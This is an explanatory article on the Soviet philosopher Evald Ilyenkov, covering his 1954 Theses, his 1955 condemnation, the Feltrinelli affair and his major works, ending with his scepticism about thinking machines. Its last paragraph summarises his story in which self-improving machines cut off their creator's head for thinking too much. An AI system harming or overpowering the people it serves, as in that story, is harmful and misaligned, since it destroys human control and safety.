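# Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979): the life, work and reputation of a Soviet Marxist philosopher

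## Who was Ilyenkov, and why did Moscow State University stop him teaching in 1955?

Evald Vasilyevich Ilyenkov (1924–1979) was a Soviet Marxist philosopher. He held that philosophy is the science of thinking, and that thinking arises in what people do together, not in the brain alone. For most of his life he worked at the Institute of Philosophy of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow, where he wrote a well-known book on the method of Marx's *Capital*. He also taught briefly at Moscow State University, which stopped him teaching in 1955 after he and a colleague, Valentin Korovikov, wrote fifteen theses on the subject matter of philosophy.

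Two junior lecturers, both convinced Marxists, held that philosophy studies thinking, while their seniors held that it studies the world. This quarrel, which looks slight from outside, could end a career because of what the Soviet state wanted from philosophy.

### Soviet philosophy before 1954

The official philosophy was dialectical materialism, or "diamat", which teachers presented as a finished doctrine of the most general laws of nature, society and thought. Dialectics came from Hegel, who held that things develop through their own contradictions. Marx and Engels kept that idea but rejected Hegel's belief that reality is fundamentally mind. In 1938 Stalin gave the doctrine a fixed form in a chapter of the party's official history, the *Short Course*. He listed four features of dialectics: everything is connected, everything changes, gradual changes in quantity turn into sudden changes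 in quality, and opposites struggle inside things. He also listed three features of materialism: the world is material, matter comes before mind, and people can know the world. He called dialectical materialism the world outlook of the party.

Students learned the list through stock examples, some of which Ochkina (2024) recalls in *Философия и жизнь Эвальда Ильенкова*. Water boiling into steam illustrated the passage of quantity into quality, and the cycle of the seasons illustrated the unity and struggle of opposites. She remarks that nobody could get from such sentences to the analysis of an actual society.

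Philosophers who departed from the official line had reason to be afraid. In the 1920s the leading figure in Soviet philosophy was Abram Deborin, whose school gave Hegel a large part in Marxism. Deborin had only just won a public dispute over philosophy when the party turned on him, around 1930. Menshikova (2016) writes in *Нет философии, кроме гносеологии, и Ильенков — пророк ее* that he had refused to slander his associates in public and to declare Stalin the chief authority in philosophy. The verdict was "Menshevising idealism", a phrase that joined a philosophical error to the name of the Mensheviks, the Bolsheviks' defeated rivals. Deborin survived in disgrace, but the state exiled his pupils and later sent them to camps or shot them, and anyone who heard the phrase in 1955 knew this. In *Советские философы поколения 1920-х годов*, a collective portrait of that generation of Soviet philosophers,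 the historian Sergei Korsakov (2022) concludes that nearly all of them died in Stalin's repressions.

In *Пронзительный исторический документ*, Levin (2016) takes the view that after the war, living professional work survived only in the history of philosophy. In June 1947 the party's ideologist Andrei Zhdanov led a ten-day discussion of a textbook by Georgy Aleksandrov, and brought that field into line too. Ilyenkov, who was a student at the time, later said that his teachers had taught him to memorise phrases rather than to understand the Marxist classics.

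Hegel was a particularly risky subject at Moscow University. Zinovy Beletsky, who headed the department of dialectical materialism, had written to Stalin during the war that classical German philosophy was the ideology of fascism. Stalin then declared it an aristocratic reaction to the French Revolution and to French materialism. Teodor Oizerman, later Ilyenkov's supervisor, told this story in a 1992 interview that Korsakov (2017) published as *Академик Ойзерман о времени и о себе*. Oizerman had heard it second-hand from party officials, but he experienced the consequences himself, since he had to lecture on Hegel under Beletsky's scrutiny.

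### From Smolensk to the Institute of Philosophy

Ilyenkov came from a privileged Soviet family. He was born in Smolensk on 18 February 1924 and grew up in a writers' house in central Moscow. His mother was a schoolteacher, and his father, Vasily Ilyenkov, was a novelist who won a Stalin Prize. In 1941 he entered IFLI, the Moscow institute for philosophy, literature and history, where his teacher Boris Chernyshev introduced him to Hegel. *Философский факультет МГУ имени М.В. Ломоносова* (2011), a history of the faculty, records that in December 1941 the authorities moved IFLI's philosophers into Moscow State University, then evacuated to Ashkhabad.

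The army called him up in August 1942. He trained until October 1943 at an artillery school that had moved from Odessa to the Urals, then served as an artillery officer as far as Berlin. In 1945 he was with the occupying forces, and a photograph from that time shows him at Hegel's grave. According to Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald*, a Moscow art school turned him down after the war. He was studying philosophy again in February 1946, so the army must have released him by then.

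He graduated with distinction in 1950 and stayed on as Oizerman's graduate student. Oizerman remembered an examination in the history of philosophy at which Ilyenkov knew almost nothing about Locke and had evidently read only Hegel. When asked about Hegel, he explained the *Science of Logic* with real independence and drew parallels with Marx. The examiner was astonished but still gave him the lowest pass, and Ilyenkov never tried to improve the mark.

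Ilyenkov wrote two versions of his dissertation on the dialectics of Marx's *Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*, the first to satisfy himself. Oizerman covered its margins with objections and kept asking where Marx had said such things, so Ilyenkov set the manuscript aside and wrote a safer one in the six months he had left. Maidansky and Illesh (2024) base this account, in *Э.В. Ильенков и Московский логический кружок*, on the papers Ilyenkov left. He defended the safer version in autumn 1953.

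Ochkina and Filosofia both say that Ilyenkov joined the Institute of Philosophy in 1953. Oizerman claimed to have found him the place after the university dismissed him, by asking Aleksandrov, the Institute's director, to take him. The earlier date is much more likely. Oizerman remembered the order of events poorly. In the same interview he said that Ilyenkov prepared his candidate's dissertation at the Institute after the dismissal, when in fact he had defended it two years earlier. Aleksandrov had also left the Institute to become minister of culture, and by 1955 its director was Pyotr Fedoseev. Oizerman may well have recommended his pupil, but if he asked Aleksandrov as director, he did so before the scandal. The earlier date means that in 1955 Ilyenkov, unlike Korovikov, had a second post to fall back on.

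### The argument of the Theses

Ilyenkov and Korovikov wrote the Theses in April 1954, when both were junior lecturers in Oizerman's department of the history of foreign philosophy. According to the full title, their subject is how philosophy and the knowledge of nature and society have been connected through history. The text, available in Spanish as *Tesis sobre la cuestión de la correlación de la filosofía* (2019), is a historical argument with a conclusion about the present.

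It opens with the question of what social need philosophy could meet that religion, art, law and politics could not. Ilyenkov and Korovikov rejected the common answer that people had many separate pieces of knowledge and wanted a picture of the whole, because early Greece had no separate sciences to put together. It had one undivided body of inquiry, which was new because it explained nature and society by theoretical thinking, where religion had explained them by myth. Philosophy and science therefore began as the same thing.

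Then the sciences split off from philosophy. Philosophers, left with a discipline of their own, took it for a "science of sciences" that could reach a deeper essence of the world than any particular inquiry. Idealists encouraged this by insisting that ordinary knowledge must always fall short. But materialists before Marx shared the illusion, and the two men thought they could explain why. From the sixteenth century, facts accumulated faster than scientists could think them through. While scientists were busy sorting and classifying, philosophers, who were better trained in concepts, often did understand the same phenomena more deeply. They wrongly concluded that science by its nature needs philosophy to complete it, when it needed such help only at that stage of its development.

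Ilyenkov and Korovikov argued that throughout this history philosophers had really been studying the categories of scientific thought, such as cause, essence and quantity. Nobody can do science without these categories, and thinkers eventually have to examine them. Aristotle did this when he inquired into "first essence". Hegel's *Encyclopaedia* and the materialist Holbach's *System of Nature* both set out the general forms of the scientific thought of their day, although Hegel took these forms for the work of pure spirit and Holbach took them for the structure of nature.

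Ilyenkov and Korovikov argued that Marx ended the illusion by writing *Capital*. In it, political economy, an ordinary science, reaches the final essence of its object and leaves nothing further for a philosopher to find. A separate "philosophical political economy" would only retell Marx in the abstract. They held that there cannot be two sciences of the same thing, and they applied this to every field. Where a science is still backward, philosophers should help its practitioners think better instead of creating a philosophical version of it. Once scientists think dialectically, the sciences together will give the only possible picture of the world as a connected whole. Ilyenkov and Korovikov called wanting a separate philosophical picture after that "antiquated and reactionary".

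Philosophy keeps only what Engels had left it in *Anti-Dühring*, the theory of thinking and its laws, that is, formal logic and dialectics. The last thesis treats this as practical work. Engels had observed that no one can connect two facts without theoretical thinking, so the only question is whether one thinks correctly, and philosophy must answer it.

Every teacher of dialectical materialism taught the official view that philosophy states the general laws of being, and that the laws of thought are one application of them. Ilyenkov and Korovikov held that philosophers reach the general features of being only by studying thought. If they were right, half the faculty's syllabus had no subject matter.

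### The condemnation

An open meeting of the department discussed the Theses that spring. Lotz (2019), in *Finding Evald Ilyenkov*, dates the presentation to April 1954, and Bakhurst (2017), in *Punks versus zombies*, to May, before a large audience. (Ochkina's date for the council that condemned them, 7 April 1953, cannot be right, as it falls a year before the Theses existed.)

The two lecturers were popular. Enrolment in Ilyenkov's special course rose from 70 to 200, about a third of the faculty's students, while other lecturers used threats to fill their halls. He had also demanded that the authorities stop sending retired party functionaries to teach philosophy, and Levin thinks Ilyenkov's colleagues never forgave him for it.

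According to Oizerman, a separate intrigue made things worse. The dean, Vasily Molodtsov, wanted to get rid of Beletsky. He planted a stenographer at a discussion in Beletsky's department, where a lecturer named Kochetkov was arguing that philosophy is a theory of thinking and not a world outlook. The transcript went to the party's Central Committee. One of its secretaries, Pyotr Pospelov, came to the university and denounced Beletsky before the assembled party activists. Beletsky lost his chair, which Molodtsov then took. Ilyenkov and Korovikov, though enemies of Beletsky, had reached a similar formula through Hegel, whom he detested, and they were purged along with his followers. Oizerman was hardly a neutral witness, since he received a warning for tolerating his pupils' views. But his account explains why the Central Committee concerned itself with a seminar topic, which the Theses alone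 do not.

By March 1955, according to Lotz, the accusers had charged the pair with positivism, Trotskyism, Deborinism, Menshevising idealism, Hegelianism and "gnoseology", the Soviet word for theory of knowledge. One speaker complained that they were "dragging us into the realm of thinking". The charges were hard to reconcile, since positivists wanted to get rid of the kind of philosophy that Hegel practised. An official of the Moscow party committee described the objection more accurately when he protested that the two had tried to preach something other than what was laid down in the Soviet Union. The faculty's council passed six resolutions against them. It took Ilyenkov's graduate seminar away from him and demanded that both men condemn their own errors.

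The university dismissed Korovikov in June 1955 and barred Ilyenkov from teaching. Korovikov gave up philosophy for journalism and became *Pravda*'s correspondent in Africa. Ilyenkov kept his post at the Institute. He and Korovikov had written for support to Todor Pavlov, a Bulgarian Marxist philosopher, and to Palmiro Togliatti, the leader of the Italian Communists. Pavlov was a sensible choice because, by Oizerman's account, one could find the idea of philosophy as a theory of thinking in Pavlov's own book on reflection. The Institute's party bureau discussed the letters on 2 November 1955. According to the transcript Menshikova quotes, its members wanted to punish Ilyenkov for trying to draw them into a discussion with Pavlov, and spoke of an attempt to drive a wedge between Soviet and foreign comrades.

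In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes in a closed speech to the party's Twentieth Congress, and the campaign lost its force. Levin holds that only the congress saved Ilyenkov from losing his post at the Institute as well. He still could not return to teaching at the philosophy faculty. Oizerman said that another group had gained influence there after Beletsky's fall, and that it ruled out Ilyenkov's return because it saw him as simply a Hegelian.

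### The recovery of the text, and the case against it

For sixty years readers knew the Theses only from the recollections of witnesses and pupils. Ilyenkov's daughter, Elena Illesh, then searched the archives under a deputy director's supervision. At first, some pages were closed off with cardboard so that their publication would not offend anyone. In 2016 she published a volume of transcripts and letters, with an unpublished draft by her father and as much of the Theses as she could reconstruct from notes. Soon afterwards she found the original, eleven leaves among the Institute of Philosophy's papers in the archive of the Academy of Sciences. It was published in Russian in 2017, and *Ilyenkov's 1954 Theses!* (Blunden, 2019) announced a free English version in June 2019. Critics who reviewed the 2016 volume therefore had only the draft and the reconstruction, but the original agrees with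 those texts on the points the critics attack.

Korsakov objects that the Theses abolish questions that somebody has to ask. A biologist can describe the human genome and how it differs from a frog's, but cannot, as a biologist, say what life is. A mathematician works with quantities but does not explain what quantity is. Korsakov warns that if philosophers give up such questions, religion and mysticism will take them over, because science is neutral between world views.

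Ilyenkov and Korovikov expected scientists who had learned to think dialectically to deal with the foundations of their own fields. Korsakov doubts that specialists can do this, because the only science anyone has rebuilt this way is political economy, and Marx, who rebuilt it, was a philosopher who had set out to do so. Korsakov seems to be right, since *Capital* is the only worked example in the Theses, and one success by Marx is weak evidence for a forecast about biology and mathematics.

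He also objects that the whole scheme takes for granted that the laws of thought and the laws of things coincide. The original supports his objection, since the fourteenth thesis describes the forms of thought as an "analogue" of the forms of reality in a subordinate clause introduced by "of course".

Levin shows how much depends on that clause. Engels had defined dialectics twice, once as the theory of thinking and once as the science of the general laws of nature, society and thought. Thinking is only part of what the second definition covers, so a science of thinking is not a science of the whole. Ilyenkov tried to join the two definitions through the "identity of thinking and being". If thinking and being were literally one thing, or perfect duplicates, then whoever knew the laws of thought would also know the laws of being. But Ilyenkov made clear in a later article that he rejected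 both readings. He also refused to treat thinking and being as two species of one genus, because Lenin had condemned the search for a third thing behind mind and matter. That left only the reading that true knowledge corresponds to its object, which is unobjectionable but does not show that a study of thought can replace a study of the world.

Maidansky and Illesh defend Ilyenkov by drawing on the dissertation he had set aside. In it he argued that thought and reality are identical in labour, because people who make things turn ideas into objects and learn the objects' properties as they work, so that thought and reality visibly pass into each other. On this view there is no distinction between theory of knowledge and theory of being, and "gnoseologist" was the wrong name for him. The reply clarifies what he meant and gives a reason to expect thought to fit the world wherever people have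 worked on it successfully. But it does not answer Levin's point, because a philosopher who studies only the finished categories still depends on others to have got them right.

None of this came up in 1955. Fedoseev did ask a fair question: if one sets the study of thinking against the study of the objective world, what is left of our philosophy? Shreiber (2020), in *Возвращаясь к тезисам Ильенкова и Коровикова*, observes that the critics found no answer, and quotes a speaker at the Institute's party meeting that November who admitted that nobody had managed to refute Ilyenkov. Vladislav Lektorsky, a pupil of Ilyenkov's who witnessed the affair, thought this was because the dispute was really between people who did real philosophy and people who only wanted to keep their positions and display their orthodoxy. In his view, it had never really been about knowledge and being.

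The transcripts largely support him, especially where they show that the bureau was alarmed by the letter to Pavlov but indifferent to its contents. But his account is too simple as a description of everyone on the other side. Levin, who also studied under Oizerman, points out that some of the opponents, including in his view Oizerman, were gifted scholars whose careers the Theses did not threaten. Korsakov adds that a philosopher may want to study the dialectics of nature for its own sake, and that such a person had a real disagreement with Ilyenkov, even if the meetings of 1955 gave them no chance to discuss it. Lektorsky knows of no publication in which Ilyenkov retracted the Theses, but he thinks that the later writings in effect broadened their idea of philosophy a good deal.

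## What did he argue in his main works, and how did they reach print?

The Theses had limited philosophy to one subject, thinking, and Ilyenkov worked on it for the rest of his life. Much of his writing appeared late or with cuts, or remained unpublished. Maidansky (2022) estimates in *Discoveries in the Ilyenkov archive* that he never managed to publish at least half of it.

The strangest of the unpublished pieces is "Cosmology of the Spirit", a speculation from the 1950s that he read aloud to friends in his flat for decades. Bakhurst (2021), in *Evald Ilyenkov*, calls it a "phantasmagoria". Ilyenkov drew on Engels's *Dialectics of Nature* to argue that matter cannot exist without thinking, so thinking must play some necessary part in the universe. He proposed that this part was to reverse the heat death towards which the second law of thermodynamics drives everything. A communist humanity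 would one day deliberately destroy itself, and the energy released would restart the cosmic cycle. No physics supports this. Maidansky traced the idea partly to Maximilian Voloshin's poem "Paths of Cain", from the 1920s, which urges people to hurl their worn-out planet like a bomb among the stars. The introduction to Iljenkow's *Kosmologie des Geistes*, the first complete German edition, dates the text to the late Stalin era, when Ilyenkov was a graduate student. But Filosofia finds traces in it of the nuclear power station built near Moscow in 1954, so he was probably still working on it after Stalin's death.

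### The method of *Capital*

His reputation began with an article on the abstract and the concrete, which the journal *Voprosy filosofii* printed early in 1955, just as the university was moving against him. An Italian translation appeared by June. Umberto Cerroni, secretary of a society for cultural ties with the Soviet Union, wrote to the journal that the philosophers Galvano Della Volpe and Lucio Colletti wanted to read more of Ilyenkov's work and correspond with him (Maidansky 2015, *«Русский европеец» Э.В. Ильенков и западный марксизм*). The letter matters to the history of the book Ilyenkov finished the next year, known in English as *Dialectics of the Abstract & the Concrete in Marx's Capital* (1982).

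Ilyenkov used "abstract" and "concrete" in Hegel's sense, which is almost the reverse of the everyday one. Something is abstract if it is one side of a thing considered by itself, and concrete if it is a whole whose parts a person understands in their connection. The ascent from the abstract to the concrete therefore runs from one simple relation to the connected whole. The difficulty is choosing that first relation. Maidansky (2017) explains in *The Ilyenkov Triangle* that an ordinary abstraction records what things have in common. Ilyenkov wanted a "concrete abstraction", which picks out the link that makes them parts of one system. All goods are useful, for example, but people in every society have had useful things, so nobody can derive capitalism from usefulness. Marx began instead with the exchange of one commodity for another.

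His example is the equation 20 yards of linen = 1 coat. A weaver cannot tell the value of linen from the cloth itself, and "20 yards of linen = 20 yards of linen" does not express it either. The other side of the equation must be a different commodity. The coat is then the measure and the linen is the thing measured, and Marx insists that one commodity cannot be both in the same equation. But for the tailor who owns the coat, the equation is 1 coat = 20 yards of linen, and the exchange happens only if both equations hold. Within a single transaction, each commodity has to be both measure and thing measured, although the two roles exclude each other.

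Ilyenkov argued that each commodity contains a contradiction. It is a useful object and is also worth a certain amount of social labour, but its owner cannot benefit from both, since he must give up the use of the thing to get its value. Because each commodity has these two sides, in an exchange one commodity serves as the measure and the other as the thing measured. Ilyenkov thought that treating the coat as the measure for the weaver and the linen as the measure for the tailor only hid this contradiction.

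The conflict becomes practical when the weaver wants a coat but the tailor does not want linen, so they cannot barter. As more goods come into exchange (Marx adds 10 pounds of tea, 40 pounds of coffee and 2 ounces of gold), traders settle on one commodity to express the value of all the others. Gold becomes money when it takes this role. Exchange can now go on, but the opposition remains, now between useful goods and gold. The weaver may fail to find a buyer, and whoever has sold something need not buy anything, so a commercial crisis becomes possible.

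The difficulty is sharper in the case of capital. A capitalist buys commodities and ends up with more money than he laid out. The extra cannot come from exchanging equal values, but an owner who keeps his money out of the market cannot increase it either. Marx says that capital must arise in circulation and must not arise in it. He accepts both requirements and looks for a commodity whose use creates value, which he finds in labour power, the worker's capacity to work. In his example, a day's labour power costs as much as the worker produces in six hours, but the worker works for twelve. The capitalist pays the full price of the labour power and keeps what the other six hours produce.

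Ilyenkov took this as the model for theory in general. In a passage of the 1960 book that Maidansky quotes, he says that people who try to build a theory free of contradictions end by piling up new ones, "only even more absurd and insoluble". In his view, a theorist should look for the contradictions in an object, state them exactly, and then resolve them. The theorist can do this only by tracing how they are resolved in reality, as traders resolved the deadlock of barter by using money.

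The logician Alexander Zinoviev, a close friend, defended a dissertation on the same method in 1954, a year after Ilyenkov, and came to the opposite view. He held that the ascent was a technique of thinking with no counterpart in things. Maidansky and Illesh compare this view of the ascent to seeing it as one of several ways of knitting the same sock. Ilyenkov replied that Marx's concepts follow the historical development of exchange itself, which began as an occasional event among people who made most things for their own use, grew into a market, and finally became the basis of a whole economic order. This is a reasonable answer for exchange and money, but it is weaker as a general rule, since Marx himself warned in 1857 that the order of categories in a theory need not be the order in which they appeared in history.

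### The Feltrinelli affair

Ilyenkov already had a bad record when the book reached the printers. In 1956 he and two students, Helmut Seidel and Lev Naumenko, had written an enthusiastic review of *The Young Hegel* by the Hungarian Marxist György Lukács and begun translating it. That autumn Lukács became minister of culture in the government of the Hungarian uprising, and nobody in Moscow could publish him. Ilyenkov's manuscript then reached Feltrinelli in Milan, which in 1957 had published Boris Pasternak's *Doctor Zhivago*, a novel banned from print by the Soviet authorities. Illesh (2017), in *«Дело Ильенкова» и «дело Зиновьева»*, thinks the matter might have been forgotten if not for the Pasternak affair, since Feltrinelli was regarded as a communist publisher.

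There are four accounts of how the manuscript got there:

| Who tells it | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ilyenkov himself | It went abroad without his knowledge. |
| Alexei Potemkin, a friend from his student days | Arrigo Levi, Moscow correspondent of *Corriere della Sera*, stole it. |
| Vladislav Lektorsky, his pupil | Vittorio Strada, an Italian student at Moscow University, borrowed the typescript and sent it to Feltrinelli. |
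| Filosofia | Ilyenkov approached Feltrinelli in 1958, then withdrew on learning that it had published *Doctor Zhivago*. |

Ilyenkov had a strong reason to deny sending it, because admitting it would have ruined him. Maidansky, who compares the first three accounts, finds the theft hard to believe, since Ilyenkov stayed friends with Levi for years and a photograph from 1964 shows them setting off on a walk together. He prefers Lektorsky's account, which is probably right. Lektorsky heard it from Strada in person, although only about fifteen years after Ilyenkov's death, and the 1961 Italian edition gives it some support by naming Strada as one of its two translators. In this account, Ilyenkov learned of the Italian plans before the scandal and took them calmly because he expected the Moscow edition to come out first. The version in Filosofia is the least likely, because *Doctor Zhivago* was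 already notorious by 1958 and a Moscow philosopher looking for a publisher would very likely have known about it.

The accounts also disagree about when the Institute stopped the Russian edition. Maidansky says that its director, Fedoseev, read the proofs and had the type broken up before the manuscript reached Milan. Historical Materialism's *Evald Ilyenkov* gives the same order of events, but it refers readers to Maidansky and so adds no independent evidence. According to Lektorsky, the type was broken up only after the Pasternak scandal began, when Ilyenkov went to the party bureau of his own accord and told it that the manuscript was in Italy. The bureau made him write to Feltrinelli to cancel the Italian edition and gave him a party reprimand. He ended up in hospital and then in a sanatorium.

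Zinoviev spoke six times at the party meetings of 1958, according to the surviving transcripts. He said that news of the manuscript had come "like thunder out of a clear sky", and that it would never have happened if Ilyenkov had asked his colleagues' advice. He called Ilyenkov a devoted Marxist, but said he deserved a punishment for defending Lukács that he would remember all his life. Illesh, Ilyenkov's daughter, who publishes these speeches, disputes Zinoviev's later memoirs, but she grants that such speeches were part of the rules of the time and that the two men stayed friends afterwards. The speeches show that the meeting held Ilyenkov responsible for the manuscript being sent, but not who posted it.

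He kept his job, and the book appeared in 1960. Under pressure from his superiors and a dozen reviewers, he had cut it by about a third, removing the most Hegelian passages and the criticism of formal logic. He had also added some new pages. The title, which had originally referred to scientific thought in general, now referred only to Marx's *Capital*. He signed Korovikov's copy "Edvald", a pun on his name and the Russian word for "barely". The original version did not appear until 1997.

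### Coins, jars and the ideal

When Marx equates linen with a coat, the physical coat expresses the linen's value. Ilyenkov thought this relation could explain how ideas exist in a material world, a much older problem. He set out his answer in "The Ideal", an article for the *Philosophical Encyclopaedia* of 1962, and at greater length in a manuscript of the mid-1970s that first appeared in full thirty years after his death. In its English text, *Dialectics of the Ideal*, Ilyenkov (2012) defines ideality as a relation between at least two material objects, in which one, "while remaining itself", represents the universal nature of the other.

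One of his examples is a gold coin. A chemist can measure its weight and purity but will not find its value among its physical properties, because the coin stands for the labour in all the things it can buy. Yet a person cannot change that value just by deciding that the coin is worth double. The value is as much a fact for each person as the weight of the metal, although it exists only where people produce and trade.

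In *Dialectical Logic*, Ilyenkov used the example of a jar to show where such forms come from. According to Filosofia, he located the form of a jar that is still being made in the potter's activity, in the way hands and tools work on the clay. At that stage the form is not a property of the clay, which could as well become a brick, and an anatomist would not find it in the potter's body. Once the jar is dry, the form remains in it as a thing that other people can use and copy. Bakhurst regards activity as the key to the whole theory because it explains both how ideal forms can exist outside anyone's head and how a child acquires a mind by learning to act with them.

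Most Soviet philosophers used "ideal" to mean "in consciousness". Igor Narsky wrote that ideal phenomena cannot exist outside consciousness and that everything outside it is material. Ilyenkov replied that this reverses a truism. Matter exists outside consciousness, but it does not follow that everything outside consciousness is material, just as not all food is bread. Otherwise, he argued, unconscious motives would be material, Freud would count as a materialist, and *King Lear* would be a physical object like a mountain.

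A better objection behind Narsky's definition is that a coin or a book means something only to people who can use or read it, and individuals do that with their brains. If every reader died, the book would be only paper and ink. David Dubrovsky, a philosopher who worked on the brain, concluded that the ideal is "a purely individual phenomenon" produced by a certain kind of brain process. He added that the definition of the ideal has nothing to do with truth, since a false idea is as ideal as a true one.

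Ilyenkov replied that Dubrovsky had applied an old term to a new subject. Plato introduced "ideas" to distinguish things such as the rules of grammar, the laws of the state and the truths of mathematics from the passing states of an individual soul. Every child has to learn these as a strictly organised reality that already exists and does not depend on the child's wishes. A physiologist who explains what happens in one pupil's brain during a sum has not explained why the answer is right for every other pupil.

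The reply shows that no single mind makes or controls a meaning. It does not show that meanings could exist without minds, but Ilyenkov didn't need to show that, since he held that the form of the jar exists only through human activity. He is less convincing about truth. His list of ideal objects includes an icon, and to a child, a shared superstition is as external and firmly established as arithmetic. The authority of a culture may therefore explain why people must reckon with its norms, but a further argument is needed to show which norms are true.

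### From the prize to the unsent letter

Ilyenkov was also an editor at the encyclopaedia that printed "The Ideal", but he resigned in 1964. According to Maidansky's *Metamorphoses of the Ideal*, its head, Fyodor Konstantinov, had decided to give more room to formal logic at the expense of the categories of dialectics. In 1965 Ilyenkov shared the Chernyshevsky prize, an official award for work in philosophy, with the philosopher Bonifaty Kedrov.

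In spring 1965 he also received an invitation to a symposium on Marx at the University of Notre Dame in the United States. The Institute agreed, and Ilyenkov eagerly set to work on his paper. The paper argued that alienation persists under socialism, because a revolution that hands property to the state abolishes private property only in law, and the state still faces each citizen as an impersonal power. Officials who read it cut passages of this kind, told the organisers that Ilyenkov was in hospital, and sent the rest of the paper to America without him.

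In 1967 the youth newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* held a discussion on what philosophy was for, at a time when physicists had prestige and philosophers were under pressure to be useful. Ilyenkov repeated the position of the Theses and added that a philosopher should not become the sort of expert who can chat about quantum mechanics or genetics. Other participants immediately objected that he was making philosophy too narrow, and in January 1968 he complained to a friend that there was an institutional campaign against him. But later that year he defended his second dissertation, for the Soviet degree above the candidate's. Osipov (2013), in *Экзистенциальная диалектика Эвальда Ильенкова*, gives its title as "On the Question of the Nature of Thinking", and its material was classical German philosophy. He had not wanted the degree, and Illesh recalls that her mother and the psychologist Vasily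 Davydov practically forced him to go through with it and took care of the paperwork.

He probably wrote "On the State of Philosophy" in late 1967, as a letter to the party's Central Committee. In 1954 he had criticised philosophers who claimed to rule over the sciences, but now he complained of philosophers who followed the sciences as amateur commentators, while formal logic and cybernetics, the science of control and communication in machines and organisms, replaced dialectics. He wrote that Soviet philosophy had on the whole not got beyond Stalin's chapter in the *Short Course*, and he mainly blamed Molodtsov, who was still dean at the university. He also remarked that economists themselves knew there was no real political economy of socialism.

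Nobody knows whether Ilyenkov sent the letter, so Filosofia's claim that it set off another clash with the authorities is doubtful. Only a transcription survives, and even Alexei Novokhatko, the graduate student who later published Ilyenkov's manuscripts, had never heard of the letter. Maidansky adds that its complaints would not have shocked anyone, since people everywhere were saying the same about socialist economics. The newspaper discussion better explains Ilyenkov's troubles that winter, because his opponents had certainly heard what he said there.

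### *Dialectical Logic*

After Konstantinov, two of Ilyenkov's friends, Pavel Kopnin and then Kedrov, directed the Institute. In 1974, the year Kedrov left, Ilyenkov published *Dialectical Logic*, which brought his earlier themes together in a history of how philosophers have understood thought. Marxists Internet Archive's *Evald Ilyenkov Archive* quotes the book's definition of thinking as "the ideal component of the real activity of social people".

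One whole chapter is about Spinoza. Descartes had divided a human being into an extended body and an unextended mind, and could not explain how the mind moves the body. On Ilyenkov's reading, Spinoza removed the problem by treating a human being as one thing, a thinking body. This body thinks when it shapes its own movements to the form of other bodies, as a hand does when it follows the outline of an object. Filosofia points out that the phrase "thinking body" is Ilyenkov's and that the idea appears nowhere in Spinoza, so the chapter is better evidence of Ilyenkov's views than of Spinoza's. Marx did not see Spinoza as a forerunner, and in *The Holy Family* he mocked Spinoza's substance as nature in metaphysical disguise, a judgement that Maidansky says Ilyenkov preferred not to recall.

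Ilyenkov took from Hegel the view that thought shows itself in everything people do and make, not only in words, so a logician should study tools, laws and scientific theories as well as sentences. Bakhurst (2013), in *Il'enkov's Hegel*, considers Hegel's ideas the core of Ilyenkov's account of thought and its place in nature. But Ilyenkov disagreed with Hegel's attempts to settle questions about nature and history by logic alone. Marx, by contrast, spent years studying the facts of economics before applying the method. Ilyenkov relied heavily for his reading of Hegel on a study by Ivan Ilyin, an émigré so fiercely anticommunist that Ilyenkov could never cite him in print.

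The claim that logic, dialectics and the theory of knowledge are one science comes from Lenin, who noted while reading Hegel that there was no need for three words. Ilyenkov's version rests on his early view that thought and reality are identical in labour. If so, to study how the categories developed is also to study how people came to know the world. Zinoviev's circle of young logicians in Moscow denied this. They held that thinking has its own procedures, which philosophers must not mistake for features of reality. Merab Mamardashvili, then a member, complained that Ilyenkov turned ways of thinking into properties of the world.

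The sharpest disagreement was over contradiction. Formal logicians forbid it because anyone who accepts one contradiction must accept every statement, and a theory that permits every statement cannot explain anything. Suppose someone asserts both A and not-A. If A is true, then "A or B" is true, whatever B may be. Not-A rules out A, so B must be true.

Ilyenkov accepted the rule as a rule for language. In notes for a talk, published by Maidansky and Illesh, he says that Zinoviev was doing important and necessary work on the outward forms in which people express thoughts. But he liked to repeat Feuerbach's point that if speaking were thinking, the greatest chatterer would be the greatest thinker. This does not fully answer the objection, because a theory consists of statements and the rule applies to them. Marx's account of capital obeys the rule in the end. In it, capitalists buy labour power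 in the market and get the extra value from using it in production. A logician can accept both statements and call the earlier contradiction a well-posed problem.

The logician will not accept that the contradiction was in the things themselves, and neither would Colletti, who introduced the Italian edition of the 1960 book with warm praise. He regarded this belief as a remnant of Hegel. Buyers and sellers may oppose each other without any statement being both true and false. Ilyenkov could only repeat in reply what he had said about the linen and the coat, that assigning the two sides to different respects names them but does not explain why one thing has both.

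## Why did he deny that machines think, and what did his work with Davydov and Meshcheryakov show?

Ilyenkov held that people think by working through contradictions in things, and he did not believe a machine built on formal logic could do this. This view was unfashionable in the 1960s. The party had promoted cybernetics since 1961, and enthusiasts for the field expected it to settle questions about society and politics as well as engineering. Ilyenkov's ally Felix Mikhailov mentions in *The Riddle of the Self* people who were promising an artificial intellect by 2000 at the latest.

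There were serious arguments that machines could think. In the early 1940s, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts designed a network of simplified nerve cells that could represent logical functions (Chukhrov 2020, *The Philosophical Disability of Reason*). If thinking is what nerve cells do, other parts connected in the same way should be able to do it too. Soviet cyberneticists added an argument aimed at Marxists. In a 1979 book, Veniamin Pushkin and Arkady Ursul reasoned that if society produces consciousness, a science that can model social systems can also model consciousness.

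Ilyenkov had set out his position much earlier, in "Machine and Man, Cybernetics and Philosophy", written with the philosopher Anatoly Arsenyev and the psychologist Davydov. Spivakov (2021), in *Intelligent Mold, Sprawled on the Rocks of Distant Planets*, traces the paper to an April 1965 conference whose proceedings came out the next year. Ilyenkov located thinking in shared activity, so he regarded the brain as only an organ that people use in that activity. On this view, a brain by itself could no more think than severed legs could walk, and an electronic copy of a brain could not think by itself either. Chukhrov reports his conclusion that creating an artificial mind would require creating a whole machine civilisation, independent of the human one. She adds that he did not oppose research on artificial intelligence, and considered it an indispensable technical aid to thought.

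He illustrated the point about contradiction with a science-fiction story, "The Mystery of the Black Box", from his popular book *On Idols and Ideals* (1968). A cyberneticist called Adam Adamich decides that the brain is just a slow machine and builds a faster one that can improve itself. The machines multiply. One of them, a "thinking ear", learns to hear every sound on the planet. Its program still requires it to improve, but there is nothing left to hear, because space is silent. The machines set up a Black Box and drop into it any contradiction they cannot resolve. In the end they cut off Adam Adamich's head for thinking too much and replace it with a device for storing data.

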